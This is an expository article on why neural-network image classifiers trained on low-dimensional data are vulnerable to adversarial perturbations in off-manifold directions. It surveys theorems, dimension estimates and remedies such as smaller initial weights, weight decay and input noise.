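# Low-dimensional data and adversarial robustness: whether neural networks ignore irrelevant input directions

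## Data on a low-dimensional surface, and what it means to ignore a direction

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns a label. Neural networks are functions with many adjustable weights, which a training algorithm fits to labelled examples. They do well on ordinary pictures but often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small perturbation deliberately chosen to make the model's answer wrong. The perturbation is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness of neural networks in 2013.

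There is no agreed account of why ordinary training produces such networks. One explanation starts from the shape of the data. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. The grids that look like a digit or a dog fill a tiny part of the space, and researchers commonly assume that they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input has. Training fits the network on that surface but leaves open how its output changes in the many directions that lead off it. If the output changes quickly in those directions, a small step off the surface is enough to change the answer. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, call such perturbations especially undesirable, because a step perpendicular to the surface brings the input no closer to any example of another class. Whether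 a trained network is vulnerable to these steps depends on whether, and in what sense, it ignores the directions off the surface.

### Sizes, dimensions and the two parts of a gradient

Two norms are common measures of the size of a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δᵢ|. The two can differ widely. For example, shifting each of 3,072 colour values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little without the type of attack, the norm and the perturbation size.

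The ambient dimension, d, is the number of input coordinates. The data lie on or near a surface called the data manifold, which is a linear subspace if it is flat. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary locally, and the codimension, ℓ, is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. At any point of the manifold, on-manifold directions run along it, and the ℓ independent off-manifold directions are perpendicular to it.

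The gradient of the learned function f at an input lists f's rate of change along each coordinate. It splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, which are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the gradient. The normal derivative is the rate at which f changes in an off-manifold direction.

A small example shows how much can hide in the off-manifold part. Let the input have one data coordinate x and 900 spare coordinates y = (y₁, …, y₉₀₀), so that d = 901, the intrinsic dimension is 1 and ℓ = 900. Examples with label +1 sit at x = 1, examples with label −1 sit at x = −1, and in all of them every spare coordinate is zero. Suppose the learned function is

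f(x, y) = w·x + v·y, with w = 1 and each of the 900 entries of v equal to 0.1,

and the classifier's answer is the sign of f. It classifies every training example correctly.

The on-manifold part of the gradient has length 1. The off-manifold part is v, which has length √(900 × 0.1²) = 3. At x = 1, y = 0, we have f = 1, and an attacker must bring f down to zero, past which its sign changes. Along the data, this means moving x from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. Off the data, a step of length t against v lowers f by 3t, so a step of length 1/3 is enough. That step is spread evenly over 900 coordinates, so each one changes by only 1/90, or about 0.011. The off-manifold move is therefore three times smaller than the on-manifold one in ℓ2 norm and ninety times smaller in ℓ∞ norm. Combining the two kinds of move hardly helps the attacker, as it only reduces the shortest ℓ2 distance from 1/3 to 1/√10,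 or about 0.316.

The vulnerability comes from the number of weights in v, each of which is small. With ℓ spare coordinates of weight 0.1 each, the off-manifold attack needs an ℓ2 size of 10/√ℓ and an ℓ∞ size of 10/ℓ. The altered input still has x = 1, and x is the only coordinate that bears on the label, so the correct label is unchanged.

The gradient of this linear function gives the change in output for a step of any size, but a real network's gradient is accurate only for very small steps. The gradient may change before a step is large enough to change the network's answer. Melamed and colleagues therefore treat a large gradient as an indication that an adversarial example is nearby, and prove separately that one exists.

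### Ignoring, defined exactly

The pieces of an exact definition are in work by He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. Write P(x) for the projection of an input x onto the manifold, that is, the nearest point on it. A function ignores the off-manifold directions if

f(x) = f(P(x))

for every x in the region of interest. (Around a curved manifold that region has to be thin enough for the nearest point to be unique.) The function is then constant along every line that leaves the manifold at a right angle, and its normal derivative is zero throughout the region.

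The condition must hold throughout the region, not only on the manifold. For example, the function f = x − 100y² has a single spare coordinate, y. Its normal derivative is zero on the manifold, where y = 0, but a step of 0.1 in y from the point x = 1 reduces f from 1 to zero. Measuring the gradient only at the data points would not reveal this change.

Ignoring is also a matter of degree. He and colleagues bound the change in output off the manifold by a product:

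|f(x) − f(P(x))| ≤ (size of the normal derivative) × (distance from x to the manifold).

In the running example, this means that f changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, and a step along v reaches the bound. They call the left-hand side the stability error and distinguish it from the network's error on the manifold. A test set on the manifold measures only the error there, so a network can have excellent test accuracy and a very large stability error.

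The training loss, the quantity that training minimises, has the same blind spot. In the running example every training input has y = 0, so v·y = 0 whatever v is, and v drops out of the loss. Setting all 900 spare weights to zero fits the data perfectly, and so does setting them all to 0.1 or to −50. He and colleagues make the point for linear regression in general: when the data lie exactly on the subspace, any choice of off-manifold weights attains the minimum. Only the choice v = 0 ignores the spare directions, and nothing in the loss favours it. (Under plain gradient descent v stays at its random starting value, because the loss has no slope in it.)

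They also demonstrate this on MNIST, the standard set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to 98.14% test accuracy and found the direction of input space along which the images vary least. The largest variance in the data is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times the variance along that direction, which is therefore at the level of rounding error. They then changed the trained network's response to that direction alone, by varying amounts, by altering its first layer. The output for an image of a 2 stayed the same regardless of the amount, unless they also shifted the image along that direction.

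### How low-dimensional images are

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them by variance. Melamed and colleagues ran it on two standard image sets. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 components account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the counts are 98 and 216.

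*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower count for CIFAR-10, with only 5 components explaining 90% of the variance. I can't reconcile the two counts from the methods each group describes. In the object images that *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) analyses, the top five components explain about 40% of the variance, which is more consistent with the higher count.

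PCA measures only linear directions, and a curved surface can span many more of these than its own, or intrinsic, dimension. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper is two-dimensional but spans three dimensions. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that the linear dimension can in principle be as large as the dimension of the ambient space. Estimating the intrinsic dimension requires a different method.

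Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used distances between neighbouring images. If data fill an m-dimensional patch evenly, the number of points within distance r of a given image grows like r^m. With T_j for the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, this gives a local estimate from the k nearest neighbours,

m ≈ [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1,

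and Pope and colleagues combine the local estimates over the dataset by averaging their inverses. The answer depends on k, which they varied from 3 to 20.

| Dataset | Input coordinates | PCA components for 90% / 95% of variance (Melamed and colleagues) | Intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances (Pope and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 / 153 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 / 216 | 13–26 |
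| ImageNet | 150,528 | not given | 26–43 |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to synthetic images of dogs from a generative network in which only 10 of the 128 input numbers varied, and the estimates settled near 10. This is good evidence that the estimator works on such images, but weaker evidence that it works on photographs, whose true dimension nobody knows. The estimator also assumes that the data have roughly constant density within small neighbourhoods and arise smoothly from a few underlying variables, which they acknowledge may be false for natural images.

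Later estimates are much higher. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) estimates dimension using diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to remove noise from images. Close to the data, the model's correction points back towards the manifold at a right angle. The corrections around an image therefore span the off-manifold directions, and subtracting the number of these directions from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based values of 66 for MNIST images of the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and adds that the neighbour-distance method severely underestimates the dimension. The value of 152 can exceed the 86 components in the PCA column because a count that stops at 90% of the variance leaves out the remaining variation.

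Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension differ tenfold, even though it is the simplest dataset in the field, which is a reason not to rely on any particular value. The gap between 66 and 152 also suggests that the digits do not lie on a single surface of fixed dimension. Still, even if the dimension is 152, more than 600 of MNIST's 784 directions are off the surface, so the codimension is large on every estimate.

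The figures do not show that images lie *on* a low-dimensional subspace. If a subspace holds 90% of the variance, the typical distance of an image from it is √0.1, or about 32%, of the image's typical distance from the average image. At 95% it is still 22%. Neither distance is small compared with an imperceptible adversarial perturbation. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the variance decays along a long tail of components, with the largest and smallest values differing by a factor of more than a million in many of the tasks they studied. In a dataset of outdoor scenes, they estimated the camera noise and found it well below even the smallest of these variances, so the tail is not just noise.

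Approximate low dimension is thus a weaker property than the one in the running example, where every spare coordinate is exactly zero and the loss does not depend on v. If the spare coordinates vary a little, the loss depends slightly on v, which may or may not be enough to shape v in a training run of ordinary length. The variation could also carry information about the label.

### Three kinds of direction

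Researchers use "irrelevant" and "off-manifold" for directions that behave quite differently in training. One more coordinate in the running example is enough to separate them. Call it z, let it vary independently of x with mean zero and variance σ², and let the correct output be x + βz. A linear model w·x + u·z then has a mean squared error in which u appears only in the term

σ²(u − β)².

In a zero-variance direction, σ = 0, so the term vanishes for every u and the data do not determine the weight. In a label-irrelevant direction, the data vary, so σ is positive, but β = 0. The term becomes σ²u², which is smallest at u = 0, so ignoring the direction minimizes the loss. A low-variance predictive direction has a small σ and a nonzero β. The best weight is β, and ignoring the direction adds σ²β² to the error.

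The border pixels of MNIST images are an example of input directions with zero variance. The digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the outermost pixels never carry ink, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Brightening one of those pixels produces an image unlike any in the training set. *Incorporating Inductive Biases to Energy-based Generative Models* (2025) describes supplying the missing information by hand, by adding a term to the model that measures the brightness of the margin.

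Border pixels in photographs, by contrast, show grass, sky or wall and vary a great deal from picture to picture. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, study a model in which the label depends on only some input directions, and they give uninformative pixels near the edges of pictures as an example of directions it does not depend on. Such pixels give label-irrelevant directions, provided they vary. A label-irrelevant direction can also have large variance. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, the leading component, with about 24% of the variance, separates dark images from bright ones, and dimming a photograph of a dog does not change its label. Brightness may still be correlated with the label in a given dataset, for example if aeroplanes tend to appear against bright skies, and it would then help a network trained on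 that dataset predict the label.

Fine detail in photographs is the standard example of a low-variance direction that is predictive. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, after projecting every image onto part of its principal components. Test accuracy was 45% with the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which held only 20%. This comparison somewhat favors the bottom components because, as Ramesh and colleagues point out, it takes a very large number of them to make up a sizeable share of the variance. When they compared bands of equal width, the highest-variance components predicted best. But the lowest-variance band still carried label information, since a network trained on it alone reached 20% accuracy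 on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

So a researcher who keeps the principal components that explain 90% of the variance and labels the rest "off-manifold" has grouped some useful directions with the irrelevant ones. If two classes differ by only a small distance along some direction, any classifier that relies on that difference will change its answer after a step of about that distance. This sensitivity is not simply a defect, because removing it lowers accuracy. Removing sensitivity to a zero-variance direction does not lower accuracy, at least on inputs from the same source as the training data.

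Whether a direction matters depends on the task as well as on the images. In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) repeated the projection experiment on scanned lines of handwritten text from six collections in five languages. A recogniser trained on the high-variance components had an error rate close to that on full images, while one trained on the low-variance components failed almost completely, however many it received.

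## Directions in which the training data never vary

The training data do not determine the weights that act on a zero-variance direction, so their final values depend entirely on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent leaves these weights at their random initial values.

### Why these weights never move

Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step. Linear regression is the easiest case. Split each input into data coordinates x and spare coordinates y, and fit the function w_x·x + w_y·y to a target g. On one example, the gradient of the squared error ½(w_x·x + w_y·y − g)² with respect to all the weights is

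(w_x·x + w_y·y − g) × (x, y),

which is the prediction error multiplied by the input. If y = 0 in every example, the part belonging to w_y is the error times zero, however large the error is. Training moves w_x to its least-squares value and leaves w_y where it started. The normal derivative of the fitted function is then exactly that starting value, as He and colleagues point out.

In the running example, the vector of 900 spare weights had length 3. A common initialization draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d. With d = 901, this vector would have length about 1, so the off-manifold part of the gradient would be about as long as the on-manifold part.

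Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived how the weights of linear networks change throughout training. Without noise in the targets, the gap between a weight and its best value shrinks like e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ is a constant set by the learning rate, and λ measures how much the training inputs vary in that weight's direction. The weight therefore changes slowly when λ is small and never changes when λ = 0. Advani and Saxe call the directions with λ = 0 the frozen subspace.

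In their setting, inputs vary in every direction, and the training data miss some directions only because there are fewer training examples than input coordinates. New inputs do have components in those directions, so the starting weights left over in them add to the ordinary test error. In the low-dimensional setting, new inputs also stay in the subspace, so the leftover weights don't affect the test error. They matter only when something pushes an input off the subspace.

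The same argument works for networks with ReLU activations, in which each hidden neuron computes max(0, w_i·x) from its weight vector w_i and passes the result on. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i on an example x is a single number multiplied by x. That number depends on the prediction error, on the later layers and on whether the neuron is active, meaning that w_i·x is positive. Each training step therefore adds some combination of training inputs to w_i, and after T steps

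w_i(T) = w_i(0) + c₁x₁ + … + c_r x_r

for some numbers c₁, …, c_r, where x₁, …, x_r are the training inputs. If all of these lie in a subspace P, the sum does too, and the part of w_i perpendicular to P is the same as at the start.

He et al. prove this for ReLU networks of any depth trained on squared error with full gradient descent or SGD. Melamed et al. prove it for two-layer networks trained on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems. The result holds for any labels, any number of examples and any number of training steps.

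Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately in each coordinate, can move w_i in directions outside P, because the rescaled step is generally not a combination of training inputs. This does not happen if P lines up with the coordinate axes, as it does for pixels that are blank in every image.

The number of frozen weight directions depends on the span of the data, the smallest linear subspace that contains them. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) describes the weight directions orthogonal to the span as "invisible to the loss", and counts at least m(d − s) of them in a layer with m neurons and d inputs whose data span s dimensions. The rolled-up sheet of paper spans all three dimensions, so it leaves no weight directions frozen.

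A flat surface that misses the origin also spans a subspace with one more dimension than the surface itself. For example, subtracting the same average brightness from every MNIST pixel gives all the blank border pixels the same nonzero value, so each neuron's border weights all receive the same update. Their sum changes during training and acts as a constant offset, while the differences between them stay the same.

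The MNIST demonstration by He and colleagues supports only one part of this account, that the data do not constrain the network's response to the least-varying direction. They changed the weights after training but did not track them during training, so the evidence that the weights stay at their starting values comes from the proof.

### How large the leftover gradient is

Frozen weights matter for robustness only if they are large enough. Melamed and colleagues bound their effect for the two-layer network

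N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x), with the sum running over m hidden neurons.

Each coordinate of w_i starts as an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each output weight u_i is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed while gradient descent or SGD trains the first layer. The classifier predicts the sign of N(x). The training data lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, with no assumptions about their number, arrangement or labels.

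Take any input x₀ in P and let k be the number of neurons active there after training. Their first theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights, the off-manifold part of the gradient at x₀ has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

The off-manifold gradient is the sum of u_i·ŵ_i over the k active neurons, where ŵ_i is the part of w_i perpendicular to P. Training leaves every ŵ_i at its random starting value. These values affect neither training nor any neuron's response to an input in P, so they are independent of which neurons are active. The gradient is therefore a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors. Each of its ℓ coordinates has variance k/(md), so its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). A Gaussian vector with ℓ coordinates has less than half its expected squared length with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16), which gives the bound.

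The bound depends on the number of neurons only through the active fraction k/m, so widening the network does not help. For an input of MNIST's size, with ℓ = 600 directions in which the data never vary and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.44, and the probability that it fails is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Raw MNIST does not have 600 such directions, because its images still vary a little in most of the low-variance directions.

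Whether 0.44 is large depends on the size of the output. Melamed and colleagues estimate that size from the margin, the smallest value of label times output over the training set. The slope of the logistic loss shrinks roughly like e^(−q), where q is an example's label times output. At q = log²d the slope is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, so training has effectively stopped. An input on the margin therefore has an output of order log²d at most. If every coordinate has size around 1, the input's length is about √d, which is much greater than log²d when d is large. A gradient of fixed size would then suggest that a step much shorter than the input changes the answer.

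They call this estimate rough and informal, and it is quite weak for ordinary image sizes. When d is below about 5,500, log²d is larger than √d. At d = 784, for example, log²d is about 44 and √d is 28, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a short step. A short step is still possible, because log²d is only an upper bound on the margin and actual outputs may be far smaller.

### One perturbation that flips many inputs

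The second theorem of Melamed and colleagues does not rely on the gradient, which can change along the way as neurons switch on or off. Instead, it constructs a step that changes the answer. Take an input x₀ that the network classifies as +1, and move it by

z = α · (sum of ŵ_i over neurons with negative output weight − sum of ŵ_i over neurons with positive output weight),

where α sets the length. For an input classified as −1, the direction is reversed.

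This step changes the input to neuron i by w_i·z, which has two parts. The first comes from the neuron's own term in the sum and has size α‖ŵ_i‖², or about αℓ/d. It is positive if the neuron's output weight is negative, and negative if the output weight is positive. The second comes from the other m − 1 neurons, whose frozen weights are random and independent of ŵ_i, so their contributions mostly cancel and leave a term of size about α√(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than m, the first part dominates, and the step raises the input to every neuron that lowers the output and reduces the input to every neuron that raises it.

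The proof relies only on neurons that have a negative output weight and are already active at x₀. Let k₋ be their number. These neurons are certain to push the output down, whereas inactive ones might stay inactive, and nothing in the assumptions fixes how far each is from switching. (This is also why the step does not follow the gradient, which contains only the active neurons: the proof could not then ensure that the inactive ones stayed inactive.) With a suitable α, the output falls from N(x₀) to −N(x₀) or lower. The length of the step is at most

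8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k₋) · √(d/ℓ),

and the result holds with probability at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d).

The perturbation z has the same direction for every input that the network classifies as +1, and only its length depends on the input. The random events that could make the proof fail also depend only on the frozen weights, so a single favourable draw of starting weights works for every input in P. An attacker who knows the direction of z can therefore use one perturbation on many inputs, provided it is long enough for the input with the largest ratio of N(x₀) to k₋.

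### How far the second theorem reaches

The requirement that each neuron's own term should outweigh the rest has a precise form:

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

The logarithm is natural, since the proof turns e^(−½·log(m²d)) into 1/(m√d), which is correct only for base e. With 784 inputs, the condition requires 568 spare directions for three hidden neurons and 906 for four, which is more than the input has. The theorem therefore covers at most three hidden neurons for an MNIST-sized input, and even then the guaranteed probability is only about 82%. If nearly all of ImageNet's 150,528 input coordinates were spare, the limit would be about 200 neurons.

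A case that does satisfy the condition is d = 100,000, m = 100 and ℓ = 70,000, since the right-hand side is then about 65,700. Suppose that a quarter of the neurons are active at x₀ and have the needed sign. The bound on the perturbation is

8√2 × 4 × √(100,000/70,000) × N(x₀) ≈ 54 × N(x₀),

with a probability of at least 98%. If each input coordinate has size about 1, the input has length √100,000, or about 316. For an output of 1, which under the logistic loss corresponds to 73% confidence, the guaranteed perturbation is at most 17% of the input's length. At an output of 5.8, or 99.7% confidence, it is as long as the input itself. At the log²d ceiling on the margin, about 133 here, it would be more than twenty times as long.

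The factor of 54 is a worst-case guarantee, and the shortest off-manifold step that changes the network's answer is probably much shorter than this guarantee implies. If half the neurons are active, the off-manifold gradient typically has length √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. Linear extrapolation then gives a step length of about 1.7 × N(x₀).

The shortest step cannot be much shorter than that. The vector of output weights has length 1 and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so a step z changes the output by at most the length of Ŵz, where Ŵ is the matrix of frozen weights. Because Ŵ is Gaussian, that length is at most about (√m + √ℓ)/√d times the length of z, or 0.87 times here. The shortest step is therefore between about 1.15 and 54 times the output.

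Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a technical limitation of their proof. The first theorem supports this reading, because it gives a large gradient without restricting the network's width. But that theorem covers only the gradient, so the evidence for short off-manifold perturbations in networks of practical width comes from experiments and from extrapolating the gradient.

### Longer training

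An attacker needs a step whose length is roughly the output divided by the normal derivative. In the setting of these theorems, training can change the output but has little influence on the normal derivative. Under the logistic loss, gradient descent keeps raising the outputs of correctly classified examples but does not change the frozen weights.

In the running example, the output at x = 1 is w and the spare weights have length 3, so the shortest off-manifold step to the decision boundary is w/3. Raising w from 1 to 5 lengthens this step from 0.33 to 1.67. The step along the data stays at 1, because the boundary crosses the data line at x = 0 whatever w is. The shortest step over all directions grows from 0.32 to 0.86 and can never exceed 1.

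This remedy requires a loss that keeps decreasing as the outputs grow, which rules out squared error because its targets have a fixed size. The growth must also come from the first layer. Doubling every output weight doubles both the output and the normal derivative, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Even with the logistic loss, growth becomes very slow once the outputs are large.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, finding that more training epochs (passes through the training data) can improve accuracy on clean data but reduce robustness. It derives upper bounds on adversarial vulnerability that depend on the size of the initial weights and the number of epochs. The two results are compatible because these bounds cover a general family of networks and do not treat off-manifold steps separately, and longer training may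 well make a network more sensitive along the data, where its weights can grow.

Melamed and colleagues ended their toy experiments at margins of 0.1 to 0.3. Under the logistic loss, an output of 0.3 means only 57% confidence. The decision boundaries in their plots pass so close to the data partly because the outputs were still small.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Shrinking the frozen weights attacks the problem more directly. If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β in each coordinate, Melamed and colleagues show that the off-manifold gradient at x₀ has length at most

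β · √(2kℓ/m),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Setting β = 1/(d√2), in place of the usual 1/√d, brings this down to at most 1/√d. For an MNIST-sized input, that means starting weights about 40 times smaller than usual. An input of length √d and an output of around 1 would then need an off-manifold perturbation about as long as the input itself, if the gradient stayed the same along the way.

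Small starting weights can slow training in deep networks. For deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function, He and colleagues prove that if the product of all the layers starts with length ε, it takes time of order at least ε^(2/L − 1) to move appreciably, where L is the number of layers. This factor is about 40 with ten layers and ε = 0.01, but with two layers there is no slowdown. The proof assumes that the data vary at least slightly in every direction. Shrinking only the first layer, which holds the frozen weights, limits the slowdown.

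Weight decay removes the frozen weights during training. It adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, and at a step size η each update then multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) before adding the contribution of the data. For a frozen weight the data contribute nothing, so after T steps

ŵ_i(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · ŵ_i(0).

The upper bound on the off-manifold gradient shrinks by the same factor. Useful weights do not shrink away because fitting the training data keeps restoring their size.

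The decay is exponential but can be slow. With a step size of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.005, which Melamed and colleagues used in one toy experiment, the frozen weights halve about every 6,900 steps and take about 37,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 40. If training reaches good accuracy and stops sooner than that, the frozen weights will still be sizeable, so knowing that a network was trained with weight decay is not enough to conclude that these weights are small.

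Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for deep linear networks that reconstruct a signal from a smaller number of measurements. The signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, so the measurements do too. If the hidden layers are wide enough, gradient descent with step size η and weight decay λ first reduces the reconstruction error quickly to a level set by λ. The network's response to directions outside the measurements' subspace then shrinks close to zero within about 1/(ηλ) steps of the start of training, while the reconstruction error may rise slightly. A smaller λ makes the reconstruction more accurate but lengthens this second phase.

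They also simulated five-layer networks on 200-dimensional signals with 100 measurements each. When the signals came from a five-dimensional subspace, a linear network trained without weight decay was sensitive to Gaussian noise in the measurements, and weight decay made it considerably more robust. The same happened with a ReLU network whose signals came from three such subspaces. Random noise is a milder test than a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

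Weight decay can increase a network's error when λ is large. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a function of three data coordinates, with two spare coordinates that were zero in training. As λ increased, the output varied less off the subspace, but training and test loss both rose. They conclude that λ needs careful tuning and warn that weight decay may make a classifier less reliable when the data surface is nearly flat. An alternative is to search directly for the smallest weights that fit the data. In *Minnorm training* (2018), an algorithm that does this removed the frozen part of linear networks, and the test error no longer depended on the size of the starting weights.

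### Experiments on the two remedies

In their simplest experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 100 on seven points spaced along a diagonal line in the plane. They trained it once with default settings, once with starting weights a third as large, and once with weight decay. Unlike in the theory, both layers were trained and the neurons had bias terms. The default network's decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Smaller starting weights and weight decay each moved it much further away. A five-layer network showed the same pattern, as did a two-layer network trained on a grid of 25 points in three dimensions, where each change left the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane containing the data.

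The second theorem requires many more spare directions than neurons. These cases have one spare direction and at least 100 neurons, so they show that the effect also occurs where the proof does not apply. Another version of the grid experiment placed the data plane at a height of 0.5 above the origin. The inputs then spanned all three dimensions, so training could change the weights on the height coordinate. The default boundary still came close to the data.

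In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues measured how far attacks moved input points. They trained three-layer networks on two datasets with 784 input coordinates: random points from a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, then attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. They restricted one version of the attack to directions within the data subspace and another to directions perpendicular to it, and let a third move in any direction.

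Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for attacks off the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks along the subspace. The frozen-weight account predicts this pattern. It also limits the remedy, because once leaving the subspace requires a large perturbation, an attacker can move along it instead, and smaller starting weights do little to prevent that.

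Projecting the MNIST images onto 32 components removes all variation in the other 752 directions, so the data meet the theory's assumption exactly. Raw MNIST images vary slightly in most of those directions. The loss gradient there is small but not zero, so shrinking the first layer could have a different effect.

### How depth changes the normal derivative

In a network with more than one layer, the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data stay fixed, but the later layers still change. Because the later layers multiply the first layer's output, the normal derivative can grow or shrink. He and colleagues analyse this for deep linear networks, where the product of all L weight matrices is a single vector w = (w_x, w_y), and w_y is the normal derivative. They assume very small training steps and layers that start out balanced, meaning roughly that the weights of neighbouring layers match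 in size.

With data that have no variation in y, their equation for w_y is

dw_y/dt = −(L − 1) · ‖w‖^(−2/L) · (w_x · ∂J/∂w_x) · w_y,

where J is the loss. For L = 1 the right-hand side is zero, as in ordinary linear regression. For deeper networks w_y keeps its direction but changes in length, and the sign of w_x · ∂J/∂w_x determines which way. If lowering the loss requires smaller weights on the data coordinates, this product is positive and w_y shrinks. If it requires larger ones, w_y grows.

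Their Theorem 2.4 uses this to derive bounds for two regions of starting points. With a single data coordinate whose best weight is w_x*, the normal derivative shrinks if w_x starts beyond w_x* and grows if w_x starts between zero and w_x*. With several data coordinates, the normal derivative grows if w_x starts inside an ellipsoid that passes through the origin and w_x*. The theorem assumes that the weights do not cross the ellipsoid's surface during training.

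The equations also imply a simple exact relation. Comparing the growth rate of ‖w_y‖ with that of ‖w‖ gives

‖w_y‖ = c · ‖w‖^(1 − 1/L),

where the constant c depends only on the starting point. The normal derivative rises or falls with the overall size of the weights, and more closely so in deeper networks. The table applies the relation to one data coordinate and one spare coordinate, with w_x* = 1.

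| Layers L | Final w_y from a start at w_x = 2, w_y = 1 | Final w_y from a start at w_x = 0.1, w_y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Training a five-layer network from the large start shrinks its normal derivative by about 40%, while training it from the small start raises the derivative to more than five times its initial value. Depth therefore helps only if the weights start out too large, and it partly undoes the benefit of starting with a small w. This happens because the later layers, as they grow to fit the data, amplify the frozen part of the weights along with the useful part.

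Deep ReLU networks have no comparable exact relation, but He and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the output varies off the subspace. The bound contains the squared size of the frozen weights multiplied by the squared norms of all the weight matrices from the third layer on. They say the bound is by no means sharp. In their experiments, the squared change in output grew with the squared size of the frozen weights, consistent with the bound. Networks with one hidden layer behaved noticeably differently from deeper ones.

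The bound also holds when the later layers are narrow. A narrow layer can pass on only a few combinations of its inputs. But the contribution of the spare coordinates is zero throughout training, so the later layers have no examples from which to learn to remove it. When a test input has a component off the subspace, the frozen weights mix it into the first layer's output, and it can pass through the narrow layer with the useful signal.

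## What noise around the data does to the learned function

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, for example because of camera noise. When the spare coordinates have a positive variance σ², the loss depends on the weights that act on them, so training can change those weights. Whether training makes them smaller depends on σ, the number of training examples N and how long training lasts.

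Training can involve input noise, which changes the input, label noise, which changes the target, and mini-batch noise, which comes from SGD's random choice of examples at each step. Only input noise takes the data off the manifold. If the spare coordinates are exactly zero, label noise and mini-batch noise leave the frozen weights at their initial values, because these weights stay frozen for any labels and under SGD.

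Input noise can be part of the data, so that each example keeps the same noise throughout training, or the training algorithm can draw new noise each time it uses an example. This difference matters a great deal when N is small.

### Input noise as a penalty on the normal derivative

Take a training point x on the manifold with target g, and move it to x + n, where n is off-manifold noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each spare direction. For small noise,

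f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + n·∇⊥f + ½ nᵀHn,

where ∇⊥f is the off-manifold part of the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring the error and averaging over n gives, up to order σ²,

average of (f(x + n) − g)² ≈ (f(x) − g)² + σ²‖∇⊥f‖² + σ²(f(x) − g)·Δ⊥f,

where Δ⊥f is the sum of the second derivatives in the spare directions. The terms with a single factor of n have disappeared because n is as likely to point one way as the other.

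Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the last term can be neglected at the minimum. It is of order σ⁴ there, because the function that minimises the noisy loss differs from the average target only by an amount of order σ². This leaves the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared normal derivative. The argument requires small noise, enough data to average over it, and a network flexible enough to fit the average target at each input.

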